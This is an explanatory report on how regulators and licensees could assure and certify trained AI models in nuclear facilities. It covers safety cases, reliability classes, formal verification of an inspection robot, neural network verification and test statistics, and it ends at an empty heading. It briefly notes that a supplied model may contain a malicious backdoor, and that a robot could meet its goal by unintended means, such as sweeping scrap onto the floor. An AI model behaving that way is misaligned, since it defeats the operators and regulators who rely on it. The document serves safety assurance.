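# Certifying Autonomous AI in Radioactive Environments, and the Limits on Automating Nuclear Facilities

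## What AI would decide at a nuclear site, and what its operator must prove

Nuclear sites run a great deal of equipment automatically, using rules that engineers wrote in advance. Current artificial intelligence (AI) uses trained models, which get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by engineers. Nuclear operators would like to use such models to control robots in places too radioactive for people, and some proposals extend to running reactors.

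A robot sorting waste in a sealed cell, a thick-walled room that people cannot safely enter, might face a heap of cut pipe, rags and old cans. It has to pick out an object, recognise it and drop it into the right container, and no engineer can list every possible heap beforehand. A mistake could put a can in the wrong bin or, at worst, a gripper through the wall of a container. By contrast, a mistake by a program that adjusts a reactor's power through the day to follow electricity demand would affect the chain reaction.

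Before an AI system at a nuclear site may act on its own, it must be good at the task, and its operator must be able to show a regulator that its errors are tolerable. A robot that sorts waste better than a person with a joystick could still be kept out of use because nobody can produce evidence that it will keep doing so safely.

### Automation, autonomy and the cost of an error

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, that distinguishes automation from autonomy. It defines automation as carrying out a specific task by rules fixed in advance. Its example is the reactor protection system, which acts when a process measurement such as pressure passes a set limit.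 A tester can feed in a false pressure signal and watch the reactor trip (shut down). Autonomy means a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before it went into service.

The distinction between automation and autonomy does not depend on whether a person is watching. A controller that moves control rods by a fixed formula is automation, even if it runs unattended for a year. Using AI does not always make a system autonomous either. CNSC, ONR and NRC note that many AI tools only help a person decide, and that engineers can build autonomous systems without AI.

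The regulators then place uses of AI on a chart with four regions. One axis runs from AI that assists human decisions to AI that decides, either under human supervision or with hardly any human intervention. The other axis is the significance of a failure. AI assists in region one and decides in region two, and in both a failure matters little. AI assists in region three and decides in region four, where a failure in either region could significantly affect safety or security.

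Region three would include software that helps to design or maintain a safety system. People have time to check the AI's output before acting on it, but an error they miss can remain in the safety system for years. The same tool might also serve several reactors and introduce the same error in each, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In region four, a person could in principle verify each output, but not soon enough to be useful, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to catch its failures. The regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as their example, and the program that adjusts reactor power would probably belong in this region too.

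The waste robot is a better candidate for region two, provided that the cell contains whatever the robot drops or breaks. The regulators discuss a similar case, the glove box, but not waste cells. A glove box is a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves through which workers handle hazardous material. The regulators suggest that the risk of an AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. They also advise designers to plan how to recover when the AI fails.

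People can easily misjudge how much a failure matters. In another of the paper's examples, an AI studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. This could affect safety as well as cost, because with less maintenance the turbine may trip more often for no good reason. Each turbine trip can trip the reactor, placing unnecessary demands on the reactor's protection system. The chart does not help measure such effects, and the regulators do not claim that it does.

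### Four levels of autonomy

ONR commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a British consultancy that works on the assurance of safety-critical systems. The report uses a finer scale with four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. At the first two levels, a person still takes every action.

An AI at the information level, such as a language model that looks up plant documents, retrieves or summarises material, and the operator draws the conclusions. It can give a wrong answer, but it can also leave out something critical or slant the facts, which is much harder to spot. At the advice level, the AI suggests an action or flags something unusual, and a person has to accept the suggestion before anything happens. Adelard places predictive maintenance at this level, along with software that marks people on a security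 camera feed. The reasons behind advice are much harder to recover than information is to check, since an operator can usually compare information with another source.

With limited control, the AI acts without asking, but only within a narrow scope. It may move one actuator, regulate the flow through a pipe or change a setting up to a fixed limit, while an operator watches and can veto its actions. The model inside may still be complicated. One of Adelard's examples is a door lock that uses facial recognition. Its input is a face in any light and at any angle, but its only outputs are "open" and "stay shut". An analyst can therefore list the ways the lock can fail (it admits a stranger, or it keeps out an employee), but not the occasions on which it will. AI tends to be used at this level where nobody can specify the right output for every input, because otherwise a conventional program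 would do the job.

A fully autonomous AI plans and carries out sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, usually with little oversight. Adelard doubts that anyone could identify all the sequences such a system might choose, let alone work out which are safe. A monitor could therefore detect an unsafe state only after the plant had entered it. For now Adelard expects full autonomy only where every possible behaviour is demonstrably safe, which in practice means uses with no safety significance or uses confined by physical limits, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

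A system's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how hard it is to justify. In the two opening examples, the waste robot counts as fully autonomous because it plans its own picks and movements, while the reactor program has only limited control because it may adjust just one setting within a narrow band. Yet the robot may well be easier to justify, because its cell limits the harm it can do. Adelard offers the levels as illustrations, and one system can span several of them. It recommends more firmly that research first work out how to assure systems up to limited control and leave full autonomy until later.

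### What it means to "certify" an AI

The three regulators require licensees, the organisations legally responsible for nuclear sites, to demonstrate that the risks of their activities are under control. A regulator that accepts AI does so "in a given situation", and the other two need not accept a similar use. The joint paper describes no certificate that would let anyone install a trained model once an authority had tested it. Its reading list does include one certification scheme, IEEE CertifAIEd, but that comes from an engineers' association and assesses the ethics of autonomous systems.

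In the United Kingdom, a licensee shows that an activity is acceptably safe through a safety case, which documents its claims, arguments and evidence. Condition 14 of the standard UK nuclear licence conditions requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and condition 23, on operating rules, requires it to produce an adequate one. In the United States, the NRC also licenses a facility and its operator, under Part 50 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, and would consider an AI as part of the licensee's activities there.

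CNSC, ONR and NRC sketch how such an argument would start. Suppose a licensee wants an AI in the control room to help reactor operators make decisions. No standard covers this, so a regulator could reasonably expect the licensee to collect the closest standards (on control rooms, safety software and the classification of systems), identify where they do not fit an AI, and propose a way to address each gap. That might be an AI technique that gives some insight into how the model fails, or a conventional system to which the existing standards fully apply.

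The joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. The NRC has since reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, finishing in October 2024. It reports that the existing framework is generally sufficient for AI, though clarification or further guidance may help in particular areas. (Its web page now uses the term "super intelligence" where the older documents have "artificial intelligence".) The NRC is also writing a paper with French and German partners, but it is about how regulators can use language software in their own work, for instance to sort event reports.

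Adelard lists the AI work of ONR, the British regulator, up to March 2026. The list includes a 2020 review of existing regulation, a 2023 trial with industry for which Adelard drafted example safety cases, an April 2024 strategy paper, and the joint paper. It includes no guide for inspectors on assessing an AI, so a British licensee would have its case assessed largely against guides that ONR wrote with conventional equipment in mind.

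### Tolerable, and as low as reasonably practicable

In a UK safety case, employers must demonstrate that they have reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires. A licensee may stop reducing a risk only when doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

ALARP requires more than tolerable risk, as an example from Adelard shows. Suppose a simple device keeps an AI's output within a range in which every value is safe. The AI can then do no immediate harm, so the risk is tolerable, but the same would be true of a random number generator. To satisfy ALARP, the licensee must also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional component. An AI can fail this test because it is useless or because a simpler component would have been enough. The three regulators similarly cite the engineering principle that technology should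 be as simple as possible, and add that AI may turn out to be the wrong choice.

Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build sufficient confidence in the behaviour of the AI component, the trained model. The licensee's argument therefore has to cover the whole system of equipment, software and people around it. The licensee can claim that the AI's errors cause no hazard, that other equipment or a person will stop a hazard from developing, or that the AI removes greater risks than it introduces. The glove box argument is mostly of the last kind, because the workers' dose is certain while damage to the containment is only possible. Real cases will use different claims for different hazards.

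### Categories, classes and failure probabilities

The strength of evidence required depends on the consequences of a failure. ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) sets out the UK method, which identifies safety functions before considering equipment. A safety function is something that must happen for the site to be safe. A reactor has three fundamental ones: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core and confining radioactive material. Confinement also applies in a waste cell, where controlling direct exposure to radiation may count as a separate function.

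Each function falls into Category A if it plays a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B if it makes a significant contribution, and Category C otherwise. In ONR's example scheme, the category depends first on the dose that people on and off the site would receive if the function failed with nothing else to protect them, and on how often the function is needed. The design of the equipment should not normally influence the category, so a licensee cannot normally use the quality of its pumps to justify a lower category for heat removal.

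The equipment only then gets a class, from 1 to 3, which reflects how much the function relies on it. ONR gives each class a band for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails to act correctly when called upon. For equipment that works continuously, the same figures apply as failures per year. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) narrows the bands for anything that depends on software. The table shows both sets of bands.

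| Class | Role of the equipment | Band of failure probability per demand | Usual claim if computer-based | Best claim if computer-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means of a Category A function | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | Significant contribution to Category A, or principal means of Category B | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Any other contribution to a safety function | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

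ONR wants licensees to claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for software, unless they can make a sufficiently robust case for higher reliability. With current techniques, the best figure they can justify for any single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. These figures are cautious, and licensees should be able to support them with 95 to 99 per cent confidence. The caution is due to how software fails. Engineers can measure how quickly pumps wear out by studying many of them, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular input exposes it.

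A licensee cannot easily support a strong safety claim by combining weak ones. Two Class 2 systems do not normally replace one Class 1 system. ONR warns its inspectors against safety cases that claim a little credit for each of several low-grade computer systems, since all of them may share a flaw. Where a Category A function calls for diverse safety systems and one of them uses a computer, another should not.

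An AI program that adjusts reactor power might in principle be acceptable as a lower-class control system, as long as a conventional Class 1 system could still trip the reactor. ONR accepts that the systems that run a plant from day to day are often too complex to earn a high safety class, and that the protection system will hold that class instead. The AI would still need scrutiny, because a malfunctioning control system can itself start a fault, and a failure in a lower-class system must not disable higher-class equipment. Even a lower-class system needs a failure probability, and CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method currently exists to quantify one for an AI component.

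### The two legs of a software case

Conventional software poses a similar but milder difficulty, because nobody can calculate its failure probability from its parts, as they can for a set of relays. British practice therefore bases the safety case on two "legs", and inspectors expect both to be sound. A stronger first leg may reduce what is required of the second, but cannot replace it.

ONR calls the first leg production excellence. The licensee shows that the makers followed current standards for safety software from the initial specification to the commissioned system, worked under a modern quality management system, and tested every function. People who had no part in the specification or design check the finished system against its specification before it goes to the site. It is tested again once installed. For a Class 1 reactor safety system, ONR gives the example of twelve months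 of testing on site before active commissioning begins.

The second leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the final product, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. For the higher classes, this examination includes static analysis, which means searching the source code for faults without running it. The team also reviews the design process and the supplier's tests. Statistical testing, which runs the system through many cases that reflect realistic operating conditions, can support the numerical claim, but ONR wants the software case to rest mainly on the other evidence.

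Problems found in either leg also require further work. If an assessment of production finds a weakness, such as poor records from one stage, the licensee must carry out extra work to address it, and this work does not count towards the independent leg. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the licensee must correct them, go back through the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent work to show that the corrected system is sound. The procedure treats faults in the product as evidence of how it was made, because the same working practices may have caused other faults that nobody has found yet.

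What the operator can prove also depends on the supplier. Static analysis requires the source code, and a licensee that buys a finished device needs access to the manufacturer's records. ONR expects licensees to make reasonable efforts to obtain the code for systems of every class, and to provide a justification where those efforts fail.

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study by Adelard, judged ONR's safety principles strong but concluded that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation, and some additional reasoning, before it is much use for machine learning. The two legs, for example, assume a specification to test against and code that an independent reader can follow, and a trained model usually has neither.

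## Why a trained model cannot be specified and proved like other software

Engineers who write conventional safety software state what the system must do, turn that into a detailed specification, design a program to meet it, write the code, and check each stage against the one before. When a test fails, they can usually trace the failure to a line of code or a sentence in the specification. Both legs of the British safety case rely on this process.

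Suppose a licensee puts a camera and a trained model in a waste cell to "separate batteries from scrap". The scrap goes on to a press, where a crushed lithium battery can catch fire. A new worker could start the job with that instruction alone, but for a trained model, almost every step that should lead from the instruction to a checked product fails.

### The training data become the specification

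To specify software that recognises batteries in waste, a programmer would first have to define what counts as a battery. The waste might include a torch with its battery still inside, a circuit board with a button cell on it, or a leaking cell stuck to a length of pipe. Even with all these cases settled, nobody could write a rule that gives the right answer for every possible camera image.

The developers therefore collect images, and people label each one "battery" or "scrap". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches most of the labels. If the labellers put the torch under "scrap", that becomes the requirement, even if the engineers intended otherwise. Adelard treats the training data as the model's specification and expects it to differ in places from the written requirements. For example, two labellers may have disagreed about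 torches, or nobody may have photographed a swollen battery.

The training data can also add a requirement that nobody wanted. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to find anomalies in X-ray images that instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. The same could happen in the waste cell if most of the battery photographs showed a blue tray. The model would do well on test images from the same collection but fail when the site switched to grey trays.

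Adelard suggests that licensees justify their data by its relevance to the task, integrity and sufficiency. Improving one of these can weaken another. Images from the cell itself are the most relevant, but there may not be many, and the damaged batteries that matter most will be the rarest. Public data sets are larger but contain a different mix of objects. Simulated images are cheap to produce, but every simulation simplifies, and nobody can predict how even a small simplification will change the trained model. Developers can include more damaged batteries than the cell will ever receive, which should help the model recognise them, but then the training data no longer match the waste.

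The licensee can also improve the written requirement. No model will separate every battery from every piece of scrap, so Adelard wants requirements to state the range of inputs and the acceptable performance, which may differ between kinds of error. For example, the model might have to find 99 in 100 loose batteries under the cell's lamps, while up to 1 in 20 pieces of scrap may go in the battery bin. A tester with enough images can check this requirement, but it only limits how often the model may be wrong and does not specify the right answer for a particular image.

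Goals are even harder to specify for a robot that plans its own actions. A robot told to separate batteries from scrap could do so by sweeping all the scrap onto the floor, and its designers would have to think of this to forbid it. Adelard considers such goals extremely prone to errors and omissions. It expects developers to catch many of these early, but not the rarer cases where the wording allows something that any person would know was not meant.

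### No design to trace and no full list of failures

In a conventional program, a requirement to reject objects heavier than two kilograms becomes a line of code that compares an object's mass with that limit, and a reviewer can point to the line. In the sorting model, no weight or group of weights is the rule about batteries, because nobody wrote one. The designers chose the type of model, the training method and the data, and training set the weights.

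An independent team can still examine the program that runs the model, and Adelard notes that static analysis could prove it will not crash. However, this program mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it would be the same for an excellent model and a useless one. Adelard also doubts that the word "fault" applies to a trained model, and prefers "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent. If the model labels a battery as scrap, there may be no particular mistake to find.

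This also undermines hazard analysis, in which analysts normally list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure's effect on the plant. As with the facial-recognition door lock, it is easy to list the model's wrong outputs but not the circumstances that cause them. The model can mistake a battery for scrap, which may start a fire, or mistake scrap for a battery. The causes might include rust, glare, a label facing downwards, or some combination that no person would find confusing.

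In principle, the model's errors are systematic, since the same image always gets the same label. Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can describe the images that cause them. Engineers have good methods for random failures, but many of them calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, and a network's individual weights have no failure rates. Treating the errors as random can also be misleading. If a building contains 200 batteries of a type the model does not recognise, the model may miss all 200.

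### Why correcting one error can create others

Suppose a test shows the sorting model labelling a swollen battery as scrap. In conventional software, an engineer would correct the relevant code, work out which other parts depend on it, and repeat the tests for those parts. With the sorting model, developers would instead add photographs of swollen batteries to the training data and retrain the model.

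Every image passes through the same weights, so changing them to correct one label can change the label of any other image. A retrained model may recognise swollen batteries but start to label some flat ones as scrap, even though the training photographs of flat batteries did not change. Adelard considers such effects infeasible to predict except in the simplest models. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a significantly different model.

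After retraining a model to correct an error, the licensee has to repeat all the tests, because the earlier results apply to the old model. It may have to repeat the hazard analysis too if the tests reveal new kinds of error. It may also need new test images, because a model that is retrained until it passes the same test may be good at little else. A licensee could reasonably decide to leave a known error uncorrected because fixing it would cost too much.

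Evidence can also lapse when the model has not changed. Suppose the model misses 1 per cent of ordinary batteries and 20 per cent of button cells. If 5 per cent of the batteries are button cells, it misses about 2 per cent overall. If the site then starts clearing a building where half are button cells, it misses more than 10 per cent. Adelard therefore wants the definition of a model's operating environment to include how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the limits on the inputs. A dimming lamp or a degrading camera can make the evidence lapse in a similar way.

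Some models continue to learn in service, adjusting their weights as they work. Such a model might adapt to the new building by itself, but it would then differ from the version the licensee tested. The licensee would have to show that every version the model could become is safe. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases, and would limit such models to uses where any behaviour is tolerable. It would be more practical to freeze the model, collect images of the new waste, and retrain and retest it before putting the new version into service.

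The licensee should keep a record of everything that could affect the result, including the data, the training method and the final weights. This is difficult if the licensee starts from a model that another company has trained, as most commercial developers do. The supplier may not be able to show where the data came from, and Adelard warns that such a model could contain an accidental or malicious backdoor that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances.

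### What the standards leave open

Two prominent nuclear software standards, IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2, were written for software that people specify, design and check in stages. IEC 60880 covers software for Category A functions in nuclear power plants, and IEEE 7-4.3.2 sets criteria for programmable digital devices in the safety systems of nuclear power stations. A licensee could apply much of both standards to the program that runs a trained model and to the conventional equipment around it, but neither provides a method for showing that a set of weights meets a requirement.

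The closest general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. According to Adelard's summary, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements for licensees. ISO and IEC have begun work on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440.

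Other new standards are less directly useful. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, describes safety properties that a car maker can use to build a safety argument for AI in a road vehicle. Adelard considers its principles useful but not directly applicable to nuclear sites. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, including risk assessment and data governance, but a company could follow it fully and still have a model that misses batteries.

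A better standard might not solve the problem either. Complying with a standard is good evidence of quality in conventional software because each stage of development catches faults from earlier stages. The stages in training a model do not do this reliably, so following them carefully is weaker evidence of the model's quality. Adelard adds that methods are changing so quickly that any written account of good practice may soon be out of date.

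### Formal proof and the inspection robot

Formal verification offers stronger evidence than compliance or testing. Engineers describe a system and its requirements mathematically, then prove that the system as described always meets the requirements. In model checking, a program constructs this proof by exploring every state the described system can reach.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to an imagined robot, a small wheeled vehicle that patrols four points in a nuclear store. The robot measures the radiation at each point and sends the readings to a monitoring station. It must visit the points in order, keep out of forbidden zones and end the mission early if its battery runs low.

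A "safety wrapper" sits between the navigation software and the motors and compares each radiation reading with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the robot patrols at full speed. Between the two, it enters Caution mode and slows down. Above the higher one, it enters Emergency Retrieval mode, stops, and waits for someone to fetch it. In both modes, the wrapper ignores commands from the operator and the navigation software. The wrapper follows fixed rules, so it is automation by the regulators' definition.

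The researchers drew the control software in RoboChart, a notation for robot software whose diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning. The drawing has three controllers: one for navigation, one for the safety wrapper and one for the motors. A tool translates the diagrams into a language that the model checker FDR4 can read. The researchers then wrote eight assertions about the robot:

- The wrapper always responds in the same way to the same events.
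- It never gets stuck.
- The robot visits the points in the right order.
- Each radiation reading leads to the right mode.
- The speed changes as soon as the robot detects a hazard.
- Outside Patrol mode, commands from the operator or the navigation software have no effect.
- Once in Emergency Retrieval mode, the robot stays there until the mission ends.
- A low battery ends the mission.

For the assertion about modes, the specification pairs each reading with a speed command: 2 for green, 1 for amber and 0 for red. FDR4 checks that the wrapper can never produce a sequence of events the specification does not allow. A wrapper that did nothing would pass, because it would never issue a wrong command. This is one reason to also check that the wrapper cannot get stuck.

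Abeywickrama and colleagues tabulate results for only the first two assertions, both of which FDR4 found to be true. It explored 209 states with 415 transitions between them, or 624 transitions with timing included. An exhaustive search is easy at this size. By contrast, the number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits.

### Probabilities and properties in the robot study

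FDR4 can show that an event never happens, but not how likely an event is. To calculate probabilities, the researchers used PRISM, a model checker for systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. They gave the robot a 1 per cent chance of straying into a forbidden zone on each move. After a successful move, it had an 8 per cent chance of a warning-level reading and a 2 per cent chance of a critical one. The battery lost 20 percentage points per move at full speed and 10 in Caution mode, and the robot had to abort the mission if the charge fell below 30 per cent. The researchers wrote 17 properties for PRISM to check, including the chance of completing the mission and the expected number of exposures to high radiation.

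The route takes at most four moves, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of entering a forbidden zone is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. PRISM calculates correctly from its inputs, but someone has to measure those inputs, and the study gives no source for the 1 per cent. If the true figure were 5 per cent, the chance of entering a forbidden zone could be as high as 18.5 per cent.

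A robot that completes all four moves at full speed finishes with 20 per cent of its charge, below the intended minimum of 30. The program counts this as a success because it checks the battery before each move but not after the last. One of the 17 properties is the probability that the charge falls below the minimum, so the method can expose this kind of oversight if someone checks the result.

The properties to be proved can also be wrong. One is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into Caution mode. The printed formula is P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], which means that the robot is certain to be in Caution mode with a warning-level reading at some point. This is false for the published program because the robot never encounters high radiation in many missions, not because the wrapper is faulty. The formula should have required that Caution mode follows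 if the reading reaches the warning level.

Another property is meant to show that operators' commands have no effect outside Patrol mode. It relies on a marker that records whether an operator has ever given a command, and the program never resets this marker. A legitimate command during a patrol therefore violates the property as soon as the robot enters Caution mode. Both slips are easy to correct, but specialists made them while working on a very small program.

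A correct formula can still express the wrong requirement. The study describes Emergency Retrieval in one place as halting the robot and in another as "immediate withdrawal". In the program, the robot stops where it measured the critical dose and stays there. A model checker can prove that the robot always stops, but engineers have to decide whether it should drive away instead.

To keep the safety case up to date as the robot changes, the researchers also wrote a plug-in that reruns PRISM whenever someone saves a changed list of properties, then redraws the corresponding part of the argument as a diagram of claims and evidence. In their wider plan, monitors would reopen a claim if an assumption failed during operation, and engineers would classify the claims as valid, invalid or uncertain after a modification. The researchers carried out only the design stage and left learning components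 to future work. Such a system would help with record-keeping for the sorting model but would save little testing, because retraining would make every claim about the model's behaviour uncertain.

### What can be proved about a neural network

Researchers can also prove some things about trained models, in particular neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams compare their tools for doing this each year. Each problem consists of a network, a region of possible inputs, a condition the outputs should meet and a time limit. The tool must prove that the condition holds for every input in the region, or find an input for which it fails.

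For the sorting model, the region might be a photograph of a battery and every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small amount, ε. The condition is that the model scores "battery" higher than "scrap". A proof shows that this holds for every image in the region, which no amount of testing could do.

A very small network shows how this works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1 and goes to two units. One outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that the total is between 0 and 2. We therefore split the input range at zero. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is again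 at most 1, so it never exceeds 1.5 for any allowed input.

Many of the competing tools also calculate bounds and split the problem when the bounds are too loose, but their bounds are much tighter. Splitting on a unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce a billion. Tighter bounds avoid most of these cases, but the tools still often run out of time.

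Seven tools completed the 2025 neural network verification competition, which had 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, got none if it failed to answer and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The networks in the competition vary widely in size. Each network in one long-standing set, for avoiding collisions between aircraft, has 5 inputs and 300 hidden units. Another set uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Several teams entered that set, which does not mean they solved it. The number of weights is also a poor measure of difficulty, because proving something about changes to a few pixels is much easier than proving it about changes to all of them. For larger networks, one of the tools, NNV, can use a statistical method instead, but this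 gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Research in 2026 has continued to address these limits. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies to verification two techniques that developers use to spread large language models over many processors. This addresses a memory constraint, since the graphics processors available in the 2025 competition had at most 24 gigabytes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) cites methods for checking whether a property still holds after small changes to the weights, which might eventually help with rechecking a model after light retraining.

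Even with faster tools, a licensee would still have to choose which region of images to verify. If someone turns the battery over or half covers it with a rag, the pixels change so much that the new image lies outside the region around the original. Nobody has a mathematical description of all images of batteries, so a licensee could complete a proof around each of a million photographs and still have no guarantee about how the network will classify the next object on the table. The proof also does not establish that the label is right. If the network wrongly labels the battery in the original photograph as scrap, a tool may prove that it gives all the similar images the same wrong label.

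Proof is more useful for a network whose inputs are a few physical measurements. If a network sets a valve according to temperature and pressure, for example, engineers can try to prove that it never opens the valve more than 40 per cent at any temperature and pressure in the plant's operating range. To prove that the temperature stays safe over time, however, they must add a mathematical description of the plant, and the result is only as reliable as that description.

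### Rules for decisions and learning for perception

Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, who co-wrote the inspection-robot study, favour dividing the system so that most of it can be verified. A trained model turns each image into a label, and a separate planner uses explicit rules to decide what to do. In one well-known design, the planner stores "beliefs" (facts such as "object 7 is a battery"), "desires" (its goals) and "intentions" (the plans it is carrying out). A model checker can work through the combinations of these to establish which actions the planner could choose.

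*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) came out of a workshop in which Fisher and Dennis also took part. It describes a trade-off between rule-based systems, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned systems, which usually cope better with large problems. In one of its cases, researchers used model checking on the rules by which a domestic robot chose its behaviour. Another case concerns routine inspections at a nuclear facility by the same type of small vehicle as in the robot study. The proposed design includes a safety system that is physically separate from the control system.

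Such a planner would make it possible again to specify and prove part of the waste-cell robot's software. A reviewer could find the rule that keeps batteries away from the press. The robot could not sweep the scrap onto the floor unless a rule allowed it. If the developers retrained the model without changing its set of labels, the proof about the planner would still hold, and they would need new evidence only about perception.

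The division helps much less when perception is wrong. Suppose the model labels a swollen battery as scrap. The planner records the object as scrap, applies the correct rule and sends it to the press, where it may start a fire. The proof still holds, but it shows only that nothing recorded as a battery goes to the press, and the licensee needs to show that no battery does.

Engineers can make this gap explicit by giving each part of a system an assumption and a guarantee. The planner guarantees that no battery reaches the press, assuming that perception recognises every battery. No trained model will satisfy that assumption. If the model misses up to 1 battery in 100, the planner can guarantee only that no more than 1 in 100 will reach the press, and somebody must provide evidence for that figure. Farrell and colleagues add that existing specification languages do not capture what it means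 for a computer vision system to be correct. They suggest probabilistic logics, but even these might support claims only about data similar to the training data.

The inspection robot has the same weakness. In the PRISM program, a single number represents both the radiation in the room and the robot's reading of it, so the simulated sensor is never wrong. A real detector that read too low would leave the robot in Patrol mode at full speed in a dangerous area, without violating any speed rule. If the reading had its own number and a chance of error, PRISM could calculate how often the robot would fail to slow down, and the researchers could use that to determine how accurate the detector has to be. A definite requirement for the perception system may be the most useful thing a verified planner can offer a licensee, even though it cannot show that the system meets the requirement.

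Designers can also write rules that allow for the model's mistakes. The planner might treat every object as a battery unless two different sensors indicate scrap, or set doubtful objects aside for a person to examine. Letting the model decide which objects are doubtful would be unwise. Many models report a confidence score with each label, but Adelard found little evidence that these scores match the chance that the label is right, and advises licensees not to rely on them in operation.

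It may also be hard to confine learning to perception. A robot that takes objects from a heap has to decide where to grip them, and no list of rules will cover every tangle of pipe and rags. In one of the workshop's cases, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm for collecting debris in space, including some on where to grip and how much force to use. They checked the requirements by proof and by monitoring the system as it ran, but tests on physical equipment still revealed gaps where the requirements had appeared to hold in simulation.

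A rule-based planner therefore narrows the licensee's question to how often the model mislabels the objects that the cell actually receives. No current proof method can answer this for camera images, so the licensee has to estimate the rate by testing.

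## How much testing a claim of reliability would take

A licensee can estimate how often a sorting model misses batteries by showing it batteries and counting the misses. Even if the model finds them all, its true miss rate may be above zero, because the test may not have included any that it would miss. A simple formula converts the number of tests into an upper limit on the miss rate, if the tests meet certain conditions.

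### From a run of passes to a failure probability

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone calls upon it. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The licensee wants to run enough tests that a system this unreliable would probably have failed at least once. To claim a failure probability below p with confidence C, the chance of a lucky run must be no more than 1 − C:

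(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, the number of tests needed is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995. For p = 0.0001, the best figure ONR accepts for a single computer-based safety system, 99 per cent confidence takes 46,050 tests. At 95 per cent confidence and small p, the number of tests is close to 3 divided by p.

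If one test fails, the licensee can still make the same claim after more tests. The calculation must then include the probability that a poor system fails exactly once, which is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Keeping the sum of this and (1 − p)ⁿ below 5 per cent raises the number of tests needed by more than half.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests at 95% confidence, no failures | Tests at 99% confidence, no failures | Tests at 95% confidence, one failure |
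|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

A system also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the claimed limit of 0.001, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. Even at 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is about a quarter.

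For equipment that works continuously, testing is counted in operating hours instead of number of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate, showing with confidence C that the rate is below λ per hour takes −ln(1 − C) / λ hours without a failure. Showing a rate below 0.00001 per hour at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Ten identical robots could accumulate those hours in under three and a half years, but only if they all did the same work in the same conditions.

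Engineers have run tests on this scale for conventional systems. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If all 5,000 passed, the formula gives more than 99 per cent confidence. An older Finnish requirement quoted by STUK, the country's nuclear regulator, is stricter. It limits the failure probability of a reactor's emergency shutdown to below 1 in 100,000 "with a good confidence". Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

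### Whether the formula's assumptions hold for AI

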